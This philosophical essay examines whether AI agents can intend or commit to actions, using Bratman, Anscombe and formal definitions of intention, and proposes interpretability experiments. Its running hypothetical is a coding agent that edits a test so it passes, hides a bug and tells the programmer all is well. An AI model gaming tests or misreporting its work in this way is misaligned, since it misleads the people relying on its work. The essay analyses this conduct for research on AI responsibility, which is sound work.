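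Bratman and colleagues designed an artificial agent around this idea. Some components propose options, a filter removes those that conflict with the agent's plans, and another component weighs the rest. The filter has to be quick or it would save no time, so it may let some incompatible options through or block some compatible ones. A separate mechanism lets an incompatible option through if it responds to a problem or opportunity that the designers considered important. The agent keeps reconsidering its plans if this mechanism is too sensitive, and fails to respond to events that should change them if it isn't sensitive enough.

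### Whether a desire and a belief could do the same

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that none of this requires a state separate from desire and belief. On this account, a desire and a suitable belief are enough to move people to act. People seldom reconsider an intention because they seldom reconsider any attitude without a prompt. They rule out incompatible options because they believe they will do what they intend. Someone who expects to be in the library at noon won't plan to be elsewhere then, even if they have no present desire to go and only expect to want to later.

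The account also predicts when commitment should fail. If intentions are made of desires, they should be only as stable as those desires. Sinhababu gives the example of Susie, who has resolved to leave a boyfriend who steals her money. She knows exactly how he will plead with her, but when he does, seeing and hearing him strengthens her desire to stay, and she changes her mind without having learned anything new.

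Showing that a network has ruled out options does not establish that it is committed to one. Suppose our coding agent reads that a scheduled script will repair the rounding function tonight. It may stop considering repairs because it expects one, without being committed to making one. Researchers would have to show that the same state both excludes other options and controls what the agent does. To test Sinhababu's explanation, they could remove only the agent's forecast of its own action. If the agent then considers incompatible options again, the explanation gains support. If it does not, something besides the forecast is excluding them.

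### A goal that persists until the agent thinks it is met or hopeless

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned Bratman's idea into a formal definition of when an agent may drop a goal. An agent has *p* as a persistent goal if:

1. it believes that *p* is not true now;
2. it has chosen that *p* be true later;
3. it will not drop this choice before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

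In symbols:

*PGoal(p) = Bel(¬p) ∧ Goal(later p) ∧ Before(Bel(p) ∨ Bel(never p), ¬Goal(later p))*

*Before(a, b)* means that *a* comes before *b*, if *b* comes at all. The conditions refer to what the agent believes, so if the coding agent wrongly believes it has repaired the function, it may stop while the bug is still there.

An agent that followed this definition strictly would be fanatical. It would keep repairing the function after the programmer cancelled the project, because a repair would still be possible. A relaxed version makes the goal depend on a reason, such as the programmer's request, and lets the agent drop the goal when it no longer believes the reason holds.

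### What commitment would look like in a network

If the coding agent has settled on repairing the function, its network should favor that option over the others before the agent states its choice, and changing the state that represents the option should change what the agent does. A decoder predicted the grid-world agent's moves much better after the agent had reasoned than before, so the agent had apparently not settled on many of them before reasoning, at least in a form the decoder could read.

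Decoding an agent's choice early doesn't prove that the agent has settled on it, because the decoder may be detecting an inclination that reasoning could still overturn. Researchers could check by replacing the agent's written reasoning with an equally long argument for the other option. If the agent follows the new argument, it hadn't settled the question. If it still does what the decoder predicted, it had probably settled the question outside the written reasoning.

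Commitment also requires the network to suppress rival options and not merely give them lower scores. This is easy to get wrong, because of how a network turns scores *s* into probabilities:

*Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)*

With two options that score 4 and 3, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. If the higher score rises to 6, they become 95% and 5%, although the lower score is still 3. A rival can therefore become very improbable without anything having suppressed it. To find suppression, researchers have to measure the rival's own activation *r*, with and without the winning option:

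*suppression = r(winner removed) − r(winner present)*

A clearly positive result means the winning option was suppressing its rival, while a result near zero means it only outscored the rival. The Sokoban network can erase a path that has met an obstacle, so networks can learn to suppress options in some form. The prompt in which Opiełka and colleagues mixed two tasks is harder to interpret. Adding a vector was enough to revive the losing task, but we can't tell from their probabilities whether the model had been suppressing it.

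Researchers can test persistence and release by changing the situation partway through the repair.

| What the researchers change | What a committed agent should do |
|---|---|
| They rename the project or add an unrelated comment | Carry on |
| They mention a slightly quicker way to finish | Usually carry on, because reconsidering has a cost |
| They let it discover that it can't edit the function | Reconsider |
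| They let it discover that someone has already repaired the function | Stop |

Checking whether a state fades once the agent thinks it has achieved its goal helps to distinguish a state that represents a goal from one that represents a topic. A feature for the rounding function may stay active while the agent writes its report, but a state that directs the repair should fade once the agent thinks the repair is done. Researchers could also leave the bug in place and patch in the belief that the function works. Cohen and Levesque's definition then allows the agent to drop the goal, and the repair should stop if nothing else keeps it going.

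Option filtering, which means ignoring options that conflict with an existing plan, may be hard to find inside a network. Bratman argues that filtering is useful because weighing options takes time. But a language model does roughly the same computation for a token whether its features represent two options or ten, so ignoring one saves almost nothing. In the model's written reasoning, each option it discusses takes more tokens, so we should expect filtering to appear there first. After an agent writes that it will repair a function, researchers could suggest editing the test instead and see whether the agent compares the two options or dismisses the suggestion because it conflicts with its plan.

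### Williams's five features

On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Iwan Williams assesses two kinds of representation, function vectors and output features, against five characteristics that philosophers associate with intentions. An output feature promotes a particular output, as the "rabbit" features do in Claude's couplet.

| Feature | What it requires | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state's job is to bring about what it represents | Some evidence, depending on what "function" means |
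| Distality | It can concern the near or the distant future | Fairly strong |
| Abstraction | It can leave details open | Fairly strong |
| Commitment | It settles on one option and stays settled | Weakest of the five |
| Planning | It prompts choices of means and constrains other intentions | Fairly strong, mainly for output features |

The assessment of distality is lenient by human standards. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise the evidence as reaching at least ten tokens ahead, whereas people can form intentions years ahead, such as plans for their retirement.

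The evidence for commitment was weakest because features for several possible endings were active together, and Williams thinks they all influence both the last word and the words leading up to it. Williams suggests that if the model wrote the line ten times, it might end with "rabbit" seven times and with something else three times. Someone can want to spend the same holiday in Denmark and in Thailand, but can't rationally intend both. The competing features are more like wants than intentions. Williams suspects that the problem goes beyond this poem, because these networks always have many features active at once, and biasing the output is often good enough for the task. Researchers might still find another representation that commits the model to one option.

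Random sampling gives another, simpler reason to doubt that Claude had committed to an ending at the line break. Given the same prompt, a model computes the same activations there in every run, apart from tiny rounding differences. Randomness enters only when a program picks a token using the model's probabilities. So if different runs end in different words, the activations at the line break can't have determined the ending by themselves.

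The model could still settle on a rhyming word later in the line. To find out when, researchers could stop the line after each word, generate many continuations from that point, and see when the endings start to agree. Agreement after "His hunger was like a starving" would be weak evidence that the model had chosen, because few endings other than "rabbit" would both rhyme and make sense. Agreement after "His hunger was" would be better evidence, because those words leave several endings open.

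### Keeping a Plan B

Friedman and Duede object that people also keep alternatives open. Drawing on recent philosophy of action, they point out that people know their plans may fail, so they often carry out Plan A in a way that leaves Plan B available. A traveller who intends to take the train might buy a refundable ticket and stay near the bus station. The option of taking the bus affects what the traveller does, but the traveller still intends to take the train.

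This is a good reply to one part of Williams's argument, since the model may still be committed to one option even if a rival influences the output. But people turn to Plan B when Plan A fails or looks likely to fail. If the traveller takes the bus three days in ten while the trains are running normally, the bus isn't a fallback, and the traveller hasn't settled on the train.

The couplet gives incomplete evidence. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit", as expected if "habit" was a fallback. Williams's figure of seven runs in ten would count against this interpretation, but it is an illustration, not a measurement. To test this, researchers could generate the line many times without interfering, then many times with "rabbit" suppressed partway through. If "habit" is a fallback, it should be rare in the first set and common in the second.

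The rival's effect on the earlier words matters too. A fallback should favour words that keep both endings possible, such as "His hunger was". A competitor should also favour words that suit only itself, such as "a powerful", which leads to "habit" and makes "rabbit" awkward. Researchers could tell which of the two the rival resembles by removing the "habit" features and comparing the probabilities of both sorts of word.

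Some philosophers would relax the demand for consistency instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases where it makes sense to attempt two things knowing that only one can succeed. A coding agent, for example, might try two repairs on separate copies of a project when the programmer will accept only one. Bratman would answer that the agent intends to try each repair but doesn't intend to succeed with each. Others propose partial intentions, which come in degrees as beliefs do. "Rabbit" and "habit" could then be a stronger and a weaker partial intention, which fits the activations well. But partial intentions make a charge of cheating harder to assess, because investigators would have to decide how strong an intention to change the test must be to support the charge.

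Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers can't interpret such representations in isolation and need to observe behaviour across many situations. They are right about the Plan B question, since a fallback and a competitor differ in when each takes over.

### Thinking of a number

A person can settle on a number and keep it in mind, without saying it, while a friend guesses. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models could do the same. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and a fixed reply confirmed that it had. They then asked about one number, such as "Is it 3?", and repeated this 200 times for each number, always in a new conversation.

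If a model has exactly one number in mind on each occasion and answers honestly, its probabilities of saying yes must satisfy:

*P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1*

Eleven of the 17 models had a total below 0.05. They answered "no" for almost every number, although they had supposedly chosen one. Huang and colleagues think the models' answers reflected how likely a guess is to be right, which is low for any one number.

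A total of 1 wouldn't establish that a model had chosen, though, because a model that said yes at random one time in ten would also average 1. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, and more than half of its yeses were for seven, which looks like a choice. But when the range was 1 to 3, its total rose to 2.18, meaning it said yes to more than two of the three numbers on average, and when the range was 1 to 20, its total fell to 0.08.

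In a second game, the models had to think of an object and answer questions such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after about 41 questions on average. GPT-4o reached the limit of 250 questions without a contradiction in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the models having no lasting internal choice of object. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games when they told it the chosen object at every step and gave it the correct rankings. This weakens their explanation, because many of the contradictions could come from mistakes in comparing objects, which a model could make even if it had chosen one.

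The problem persists in newer models. In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode as host. The host thinks of a five-digit number with no repeated digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. ChatGPT said each time that it had chosen a number, and it contradicted itself in every game, starting between the fourth and seventh turns. It rejected a guess that was the only number still consistent with all its answers. At the end it either named a number that didn't fit most of its answers or said it had forgotten.

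Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated hosts that never choose a number. One that ignored its earlier answers had contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games. Another took its earlier answers into account on 95% of turns and still contradicted itself in 12% of games. A perfect improviser never contradicts itself, because it answers each guess as if it had just picked a number at random from those that fit its earlier answers. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses to beat it, the same as against a host with a real secret number.

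The model's answers therefore don't show whether it chose a number, since it may answer consistently without having chosen one, or choose one and then score the guesses badly. To find out, researchers have to examine its activations. They could train a probe to read a number from the activations at the point where the model says it has chosen, then swap those activations for ones that encode a different number. If the model is committed to its choice, it should say yes to the new number and no to the old one, however late in the game it is asked.

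### Where an unspoken choice could be

Kocakir and Ugurdag doubt that a model has anywhere to store a number it has picked for a game. The weights can't hold it, because they stay fixed and are the same for every user. The transcript could hold it, but the user would see it. The remaining candidate is the cache, where the server stores results that attention computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The text and the weights completely determine the cache's contents, so Kocakir and Ugurdag conclude that a number the model picks without writing it down leaves no trace.

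This is correct for a random pick, since the only randomness is in drawing tokens, but it is too strong for a choice that depends on the wording of the request. A network could compute 7 from one phrasing and 3 from another, store the result in the cache, and look it up whenever the user guesses. If the server deleted the cache, the same text would produce the same number again. This network would have an unspoken commitment, even though it would always make the same choice for the same request. Researchers running the probing experiment would have to vary the wording to get different numbers.

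Models can also write a number in their private reasoning, if the system keeps that reasoning. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, some systems discard a model's reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) tests agents with separate memories. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that private memory raised consistency to as much as 100% in Hangman, but that one model reached only 16–20% in a simulated medical diagnosis. Remembering a choice is apparently not enough for a model to answer questions about it correctly.

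### Whether drawing a word is choosing it

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't commit themselves in the sense that moral responsibility requires. A responsible agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, unlike a thermometer reading, which means something only to the people who read it. It must also be able to take its actions as its own. When a program draws a token at random from a model's probabilities, the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Keshet argues that this is not choosing among alternatives, since randomness makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author.

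The random draw isn't a choice, but the argument depends little on sampling. Keshet's other objections would still apply if the model always took the most probable token. A commitment can also follow a random draw. Bratman's examples include people who pick arbitrarily between equally good options. Someone who tosses a coin to choose a restaurant and then books a table has settled where to eat. Similarly, a random draw might lead the coding agent to write "I'll repair the function". If the agent then treats the question as closed, it has the kind of commitment that Bratman describes.

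Keshet also bases the argument on models that learn by predicting human text, without generating text of their own during training. This describes pretraining but not reinforcement learning, which can favour models that stick to what they have started.

The remaining objection is Keshet's reply to functionalists that a state could have all the right causes and effects and still mean nothing to the system. If so, no experiment described here could reveal a commitment, because experiments measure causes and effects. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* offers something closer to a test. To be committed to a norm, a system must be disposed to follow it and also be ready to criticise itself for breaking it or to accept criticism from others. A system that breaks a norm without this commitment is incompetent rather than blameworthy. Bratman means a different kind of commitment.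 The coding agent could be firmly committed, in his sense, to changing the test and have no commitment to the norm of honest work.

Sampling matters when researchers want to know whether an agent had settled on a particular act. They can continue the coding agent's run a hundred times from the point just before the edit. If the agent changes the test in 60 of the continuations and repairs the function in 40, it was inclined to change the test but hadn't settled on doing so, and the random sampling of a few tokens decided what it did in the original run.

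### Drifting from a goal

If the coding agent settles on a repair at step 3, it has to stay committed to that repair through everything it reads and writes until it finishes. Over a long run, an agent may gradually depart from its goal as test results and error messages pile up, which researchers call goal drift. Drift differs from reconsideration because nothing has happened that would justify a change.

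Irrelevant cues can have a similar effect even in short runs, as when the grid-world agent fetched a key it didn't need. Huang and colleagues suggest that recent questions outweighed earlier answers as their object game went on. An agent that relies too heavily on recent text would be prone to drift, because its original goal is usually stated near the beginning of the text.

To study drift, researchers could give the agent a long series of irrelevant messages, then measure how strongly its activations represent the goal and how much removing that representation changes its next action. If the representation has faded, the agent has lost the goal. If a probe can still read the representation but removing it doesn't change the action, the agent still represents the goal but no longer uses it. Reminding the agent of the goal might help in either case, so a successful reminder wouldn't show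 which had happened.

The distinction matters if the agent started by repairing the function and ended by changing the test. It may have decided to give up on the repair and make the suite pass another way, or it may have drifted into the edit. If it decided, we would expect a fairly sudden change, with a representation of the new aim becoming active before the agent opens the test file and affecting several later steps. If it drifted, the aim of repairing the function should gradually lose its influence, and no other aim should take over until the edit itself. In that case the agent wouldn't have been working towards the edit, although it could still have made it intentionally at the last moment.

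### Whether a written commitment belongs to the network

Coding agents often write down what they are going to do and reread it later. A commitment written outside the network is still the agent's if the agent uses the text to control what it does, just as the list in Anscombe's example was the shopper's even though it was on paper.

Since the same weights serve many users at once, the commitment has to belong to a particular run, which includes the network, the text so far and the cache. To find which part of the run holds it, researchers can delete the cached activations for the sentence that states the plan and keep those for everything written since. If the agent abandons the plan, it was relying on the deleted activations. If it continues with the plan, the later activations also held it.

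There is some evidence that the cache can influence a model in ways the text doesn't reveal. Berg and Kaiser changed models' later choices by altering stored activations while keeping the text the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they have read. But in both cases the researchers had altered the activations. In ordinary use the text determines the cache, so anyone with the weights and the complete text, including any private reasoning, can reproduce whatever commitment the run contained.

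The agent's full text may not be kept from one turn to the next. Suppose the coding agent decides in private reasoning to keep quiet about the bug, and the system deletes that reasoning at the end of the turn. If the programmer then asks how the repair went and the agent says all is well, the earlier decision can have caused this answer only through what remains, such as a misleading report or the edited test, so the agent may be reading its own report and believing it.

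## Effects that are intended and effects that are only foreseen

When the coding agent changes the expected price to make the test suite pass, it may know that this will keep the bug hidden. If it wanted the programmer to miss the bug, it deceived them on purpose. If it wanted only the pass and accepted the hidden bug as a consequence, it may deserve blame, but not for deliberate deception. The agent could make the same edit and have the same expectations in both cases.

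Bratman discusses the difference between intended and foreseen effects in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), using two pilots who want to weaken an enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children inside and so terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that this will also destroy the school next door. He has worried about the children a great deal and decided that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs their deaths. Both pilots expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

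Philosophers often use such pairs to discuss the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Bratman, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, sets this moral question aside and asks how intending an effect differs psychologically from only foreseeing it.

### Three marks of an intended effect

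Bratman argues that an intended effect shapes what an agent goes on to think and do. He identifies three marks of such an effect, which Cohen and Levesque also built into their formal account.

An agent that intends an effect has to work out how to bring it about. Terror Bomber has to work out when the school will be full, whereas Strategic Bomber only has to work out how to hit the plant. The agent also has a reason to avoid other plans that would prevent the effect. If a troop movement would lead the enemy to evacuate the school, Terror Bomber has a reason to rule it out, but Strategic Bomber can order it and would welcome the evacuation. Finally, the agent adjusts its actions so that the effect still happens. If the children move to another building during the flight, Terror Bomber changes course and Strategic Bomber doesn't.

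Researchers could check the coding agent for each mark, taking the bug staying hidden as the effect. To test for the first mark, they could let the agent discover that a colleague will compare some invoices with the price list tomorrow. If the agent intends to hide the bug, it now has a problem to solve. As with the read-only test file, it should form a new subgoal, such as altering the invoices, and that subgoal should depend on the agent's representation of the outcome in which the bug stays hidden.

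To test for the second mark, the programmer could also ask for a page of example prices. The easiest way to make one is to run the function on a few values, which would print 4.34 where a reader expects 4.35. If the agent intends to conceal the bug, it should avoid that example. Inside the network, the representation of the hidden bug should suppress the revealing option, as in option filtering.

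For the third, researchers could make a log file show the correct price beside the wrong one after the edit. An agent that intends to hide the bug should delete that line, while one that only expected the bug to stay hidden has no reason to.

In all three checks, whatever threatens to reveal the bug must leave the test suite passing. Otherwise, an agent trying to keep the suite passing would look like one trying to hide the bug. Researchers should also use the same checks to test for an intention to pass the suite, for example by restoring the original test and seeing whether the agent edits it again. If the checks can't detect that intention, their failure to detect an intention to hide the bug is little evidence that the agent lacks one. An agent that stops work right after the edit is hard to judge because it has no time to show the first or third mark.

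Activity related to an effect during deliberation is not enough to show that the effect is intended. Strategic Bomber thought hard about the children and counted their deaths against the raid, but did not intend them. In *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, Rozeboom (2015) describes Bratman's view as one on which people choose a whole scenario, including its side effects, but may intend only part of it. Rozeboom objects that Bratman explains this only for people with a personal policy that conflicts with intending the side effect, and that nothing in the account stops other people from intending the whole scenario. Rozeboom suggests instead that people give each option an end while still considering it, and that this end shapes what they later intend.

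A feature that represents the hidden bug could therefore affect the coding agent's choice even if the agent did not intend the bug. If removing the feature makes the edit more likely, the bug counted against the edit, and if it makes the edit less likely, the bug counted in its favour. Even in the second case, the bug might have been only a welcome side effect.

We also can't infer much about what the agent would do elsewhere from a clean result for one edit. Bratman allows, as Di Nucci points out in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been the only bombing option. Similarly, an agent that didn't intend to hide this bug might deliberately hide another if that were the only way to pass.

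### Guaranteeing the outcome in advance

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention differently, relative to an agent's probabilities and its utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each result. In outline, an agent intended an outcome when it would have had no reason to prefer the act if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

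Suppose a pass adds 10 to the coding agent's utility. Editing the test subtracts 1 and always produces a pass. Repairing the function subtracts 4 and produces a pass 60% of the time. Doing nothing subtracts nothing and leaves the suite failing. The agent gives no weight to whether the bug stays hidden. The table shows the expected utility of each option.

| Option | No guarantee | Pass guaranteed | Hidden bug guaranteed |
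|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the test | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Repair the function | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |

When neither outcome is guaranteed, the agent does best by editing. If a pass is guaranteed, it does better by doing nothing, so it intended the pass. If the bug is instead guaranteed to stay hidden, editing is still best, so the agent did not intend for the bug to stay hidden.

The exact definition gives the same verdicts. Let *a* be the act, *s* a situation the agent thinks possible, *u* its utility and *O* a set of outcomes. The first condition is:

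*Σₛ Pr(s) · u(s, a) ≤ max Σₛ Pr(s) · u(s, a′, O fixed as under a)*

The left side is the expected utility of the act. The right side is that of the best alternative *a′* when every outcome in *O* takes the value that *a* would have given it. The second condition is that *O* is minimal, meaning the inequality fails for every smaller set, including the empty one. The agent intends to affect an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set that meets both conditions.

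For the set containing only the pass, the inequality is 9 ≤ 10, which is true. For the empty set and for the set containing only the hidden bug, it is 9 ≤ 2, which is false. The set containing only the pass is minimal because the empty set fails the inequality. The set containing both the pass and the hidden bug satisfies the inequality but is not minimal, because the pass satisfies it alone. Under a further definition, the value of an outcome that the agent intends to bring about must be the best of those it thinks the act could produce. Here, the agent thinks the act could produce only a pass.

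The definition also counts means as intended. If the test file were going to contain the wrong price anyway, the suite would pass and doing nothing would again be worth 10. The agent therefore intended to change the file as well as to make the suite pass.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep this comparison but fix the outcome only in certain situations:

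*E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as under π in the situations W]*

Here *π* is the agent's policy, *π′* is an alternative, *Y* is a set of outcomes, and both *Y* and *W* must be minimal. In our example, a repair would work in one situation and fail in the other. Holding the pass fixed only in the first makes doing nothing worth 6, and holding it fixed only in the second makes doing nothing worth 4. Neither value reaches 9, so *W* has to include both situations, and the agent intentionally causes the pass in both.

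Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system that gains most when a user falls asleep with the app running, which the system can't influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the system intends this outcome, because it is the best one possible. The newer definition avoids this implication through its restriction to situations, under which an agent intentionally causes only what it believes its act makes a difference to. If the test server sometimes reports a pass whatever the code does, the coding agent doesn't intentionally cause the pass on those occasions.

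Both definitions leave open which alternatives to compare with the act. Suppose the only alternative to the edit is repairing the function, which is what the programmer expected. Even if the repair were guaranteed to pass, it would be worth 6, less than the edit's 9. To make the two equally good, we would also have to reduce the effort of the repair to 1. Under this comparison, the agent intends the pass and the saving of effort together. An investigator would want to compare the edit both with doing nothing, to explain why the agent acted at all, and with the repair, to explain why it took the shortcut.

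Even if the agent didn't intend to hide the bug, it could still be to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness separately from intention, by how much more likely the act made the outcome than some alternative would have, with a reduction if the alternative is more burdensome. If the agent had done nothing, the failing test would have exposed the bug. Editing raised the probability that the bug would stay hidden from 0 to 1, and doing nothing was less burdensome, so the agent's blameworthiness is 1, the maximum. They also allow an investigator to use the probabilities the agent should have had, so an agent can be blamed for consequences it carelessly failed to consider.

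### The utilities that nobody has read

The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody has read such a utility function from a large network. This hardly matters for the pass, because getting it free is at least as good as paying 1 for it, whatever it is worth.

Suppose the edit also hides the bug, by removing the only visible sign of it, and the agent values this at *b*. Editing is then worth *9 + b*, while doing nothing with a guaranteed pass is still worth 10. If *b* is 1 or less, a guaranteed pass makes doing nothing at least as good as editing, so the agent didn't intend to hide the bug. If *b* is more than 1, the agent would edit the test even with a guaranteed pass, so it intended both to pass and to hide the bug. The charge of deceit therefore depends on whether the agent values hiding the bug more than avoiding the trouble of making the edit.

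Experiments on desire-like states have found directions that shift a model's choices, but not a common scale for hidden bugs and effort. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition that doesn't need such a scale. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. The guaranteed outcomes must again be minimal. This definition agrees with the one based on utilities if the agent chooses the best policy under every such guarantee and departs from the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility.

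Researchers applied the definition to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end, so getting the coin was not by itself why it went there. An agent trained with coins in various places did respond to the coin's position. In a test with GPT-4, a 2023 language model, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin. The model first told the user to call for help, but recommended the aspirin once the user said an ambulance was on its way. By this definition, the model had intended to get the user to seek help.

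The same method gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive. The model complied, but it refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge was guaranteed, so on a naive reading it had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the new wording may have made it put more weight on avoiding harm.

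The coding agent could easily produce the same false result. Suppose researchers tell it that the bug will stay hidden whatever it does, and it repairs the function instead of editing the test. By the behavioural definition, this suggests that it had intended to hide the bug. But the mention of a bug may have prompted it to do honest work. Researchers should also mention the bug without guaranteeing secrecy. If the agent still repairs the function, the guarantee doesn't explain the change. They could also try patching the belief that the bug will stay hidden into the activations, though it is hard to find a belief that the network uses.

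A graded measure might suit the agent better, because its choice can vary from run to run. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for agents that make decisions under uncertainty, to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm.

### Where the two tests disagree

Bratman's marks concern how an agent pursues an effect over time, while the formal definitions concern the agent's reasons at the time of a choice. The two can therefore give different results for the same act.

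Di Nucci describes a case in which both pilots believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy, and know that they can't do one without the other. Since the pilots have the same goal and beliefs, Di Nucci asks where the difference in their intentions comes from. If either effect would be enough by itself, both pilots intend both effects under the formal definitions, because guaranteeing either one would remove the reason to bomb. Bratman's test could still distinguish the pilots, because one may be planning around the school and the other around the plant. Researchers who had measured every belief and desire in a network could miss this difference.

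The tests can also give different results for a welcome side effect. In Rozeboom's example, an employee asks for a day off to watch her son march in a parade. She notices that the request will distract her supervisor from her colleagues' poor work, and she is pleased, but that isn't why she asks. If the distraction is worth more to her than the trouble of asking, she would ask even if she were sure to see the parade anyway. Under the formal definitions, she then intends the distraction. By Bratman's marks, she need not intend it, since she may do nothing to make sure it happens.

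The formal definitions can also miss an aim. Suppose the coding agent values a pass at 10 and values the programmer no longer looking for bugs at another 10, and the programmer will stop looking once the suite passes. Editing is now worth 19. If we guarantee only that the programmer stops looking, the best alternative is a repair, worth 12, so the agent still edits. If we guarantee the pass, the programmer stops looking as a result, and doing nothing is worth 20. Guaranteeing the pass is enough by itself to change the agent's choice, so under the definitions the agent didn't intend the programmer to stop looking, although it wanted this as much as the pass.

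Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case with the same structure, in which a student studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job. Their definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. They correct this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, which separates the grades as a means from what she values in them. A similar addition would correct the coding example, but an investigator would have to know it was needed. Bratman's checks would be more likely to reveal the aim directly, because an agent that wants the programmer to stop looking should respond if the programmer starts looking again.

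Philosophers have had trouble with tests of this kind before. According to *Aiming and Intending* (Bumpus, 2000), Jonathan Bennett gave up an earlier counterfactual test as an analysis of intending something as a means, but still thought it was the best hope of telling the two pilots apart.

Bennett also argued that Terror Bomber needs the civilians only to look dead, so their deaths are not part of the plan. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, replies that something has to make them look dead, and the pilot has chosen to do it by killing them. In Mark Johnston's version, which is harder to answer, an enemy in a fortress will surrender if its screens show that nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. The explosions bring about the surrender, and the deaths contribute nothing to it. The attacker would carry on if the civilians had secretly left, and would still have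 a reason to attack if their deaths were guaranteed in some other way, so by both tests the attacker does not intend to kill anyone. Delaney thinks that detonating the weapons and killing the people are too closely connected for a rational attacker to intend only the first, but admits that nobody has made this closeness precise.

The coding agent could use the same defence. It needed the expected price to match what the function returns, but it didn't need that price to be wrong. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent intended the error if the match and the error are a single variable, but not if they are separate variables. They suggest using a single variable when an agent can't imagine one thing without the other. Researchers could test for this in a network by changing its representation of the match and checking whether its representation of the error always changes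 too.

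## The description under which an act is intentional

An agent that defends itself in this way is choosing between two true descriptions of its edit. It admits to "making the test match the function" but not to "making the test wrong". According to Anscombe, we can't say whether an act is intentional until we specify a description of it.

The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a digital essay that reprints parts of the book, describes a man who, in sawing a plank, is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. Sawing the plank in front of him and sawing Smith's plank are the same act, but he may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith.

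### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison that nobody will notice until it is too late for a cure. The people in the house lead a government that is exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner hopes that good men will take power once these leaders are dead. The poisoner has told the man at the pump all this.

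Many descriptions of what the man is doing are true. He is moving his arm up and down and contracting certain muscles. His arm casts a shadow that looks like a face on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. To find the descriptions under which he is acting intentionally, we ask him why. Asked why he is moving his arm, he says he is pumping water. Asked why he is pumping, he says he is filling the cistern, and asked why he is doing that, he says he is poisoning the people in the house.

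These answers put the descriptions in order. Each answer gives the intention with which the man does what the previous answer described, and Anscombe adds that the last answer gives the intention of the act under all the earlier descriptions too. The man is therefore moving his arm in order to poison the household. The series must end somewhere, and Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, places the end where the man no longer understands how one thing will bring about the next. On this view, he is bringing down a government, but he is not bringing about the good life for all that he hopes will follow.

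The shadow and the rhythm are not part of the series. If we ask why he is beating out that rhythm, he can reply "I was not aware I was doing that". In Anscombe's phrase, he then refuses the question application, and the act is not intentional under that description. He may be lying, and sometimes the reply is hard even to understand, as when a man who is plainly sawing a plank says he didn't know he was sawing one. If he instead answers "For no particular reason", he accepts the question but has no reason to give. Other answers explain an event without giving a reason for it, as when someone says they knocked a cup off a table because a face at the window made them jump.

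Anscombe also imagines a pumper who knows about the poison but replies that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. If he is sincere, the poisoning is a foreseen effect and not part of his series, but he can't make this true just by saying it. Millgram notes that elsewhere Anscombe criticised people who tell themselves that a bribe to a politician is only a mark of friendship.

### One act with many descriptions

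Anscombe argued in "Under a Description" (1979) that the phrase "under a description" modifies the word "intentional" and not the act, so it does not imply that each description picks out a separate act. The coding agent made only one edit, however many ways we describe that edit.

A primary reason, too, explains an act only under a description. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) gives the example of Hamlet, who intentionally kills the man behind the curtain. That man is Polonius, but Hamlet does not intentionally kill Polonius. Davidson concludes that there is no class of intentional actions, because this one killing would have to be both in it and outside it.

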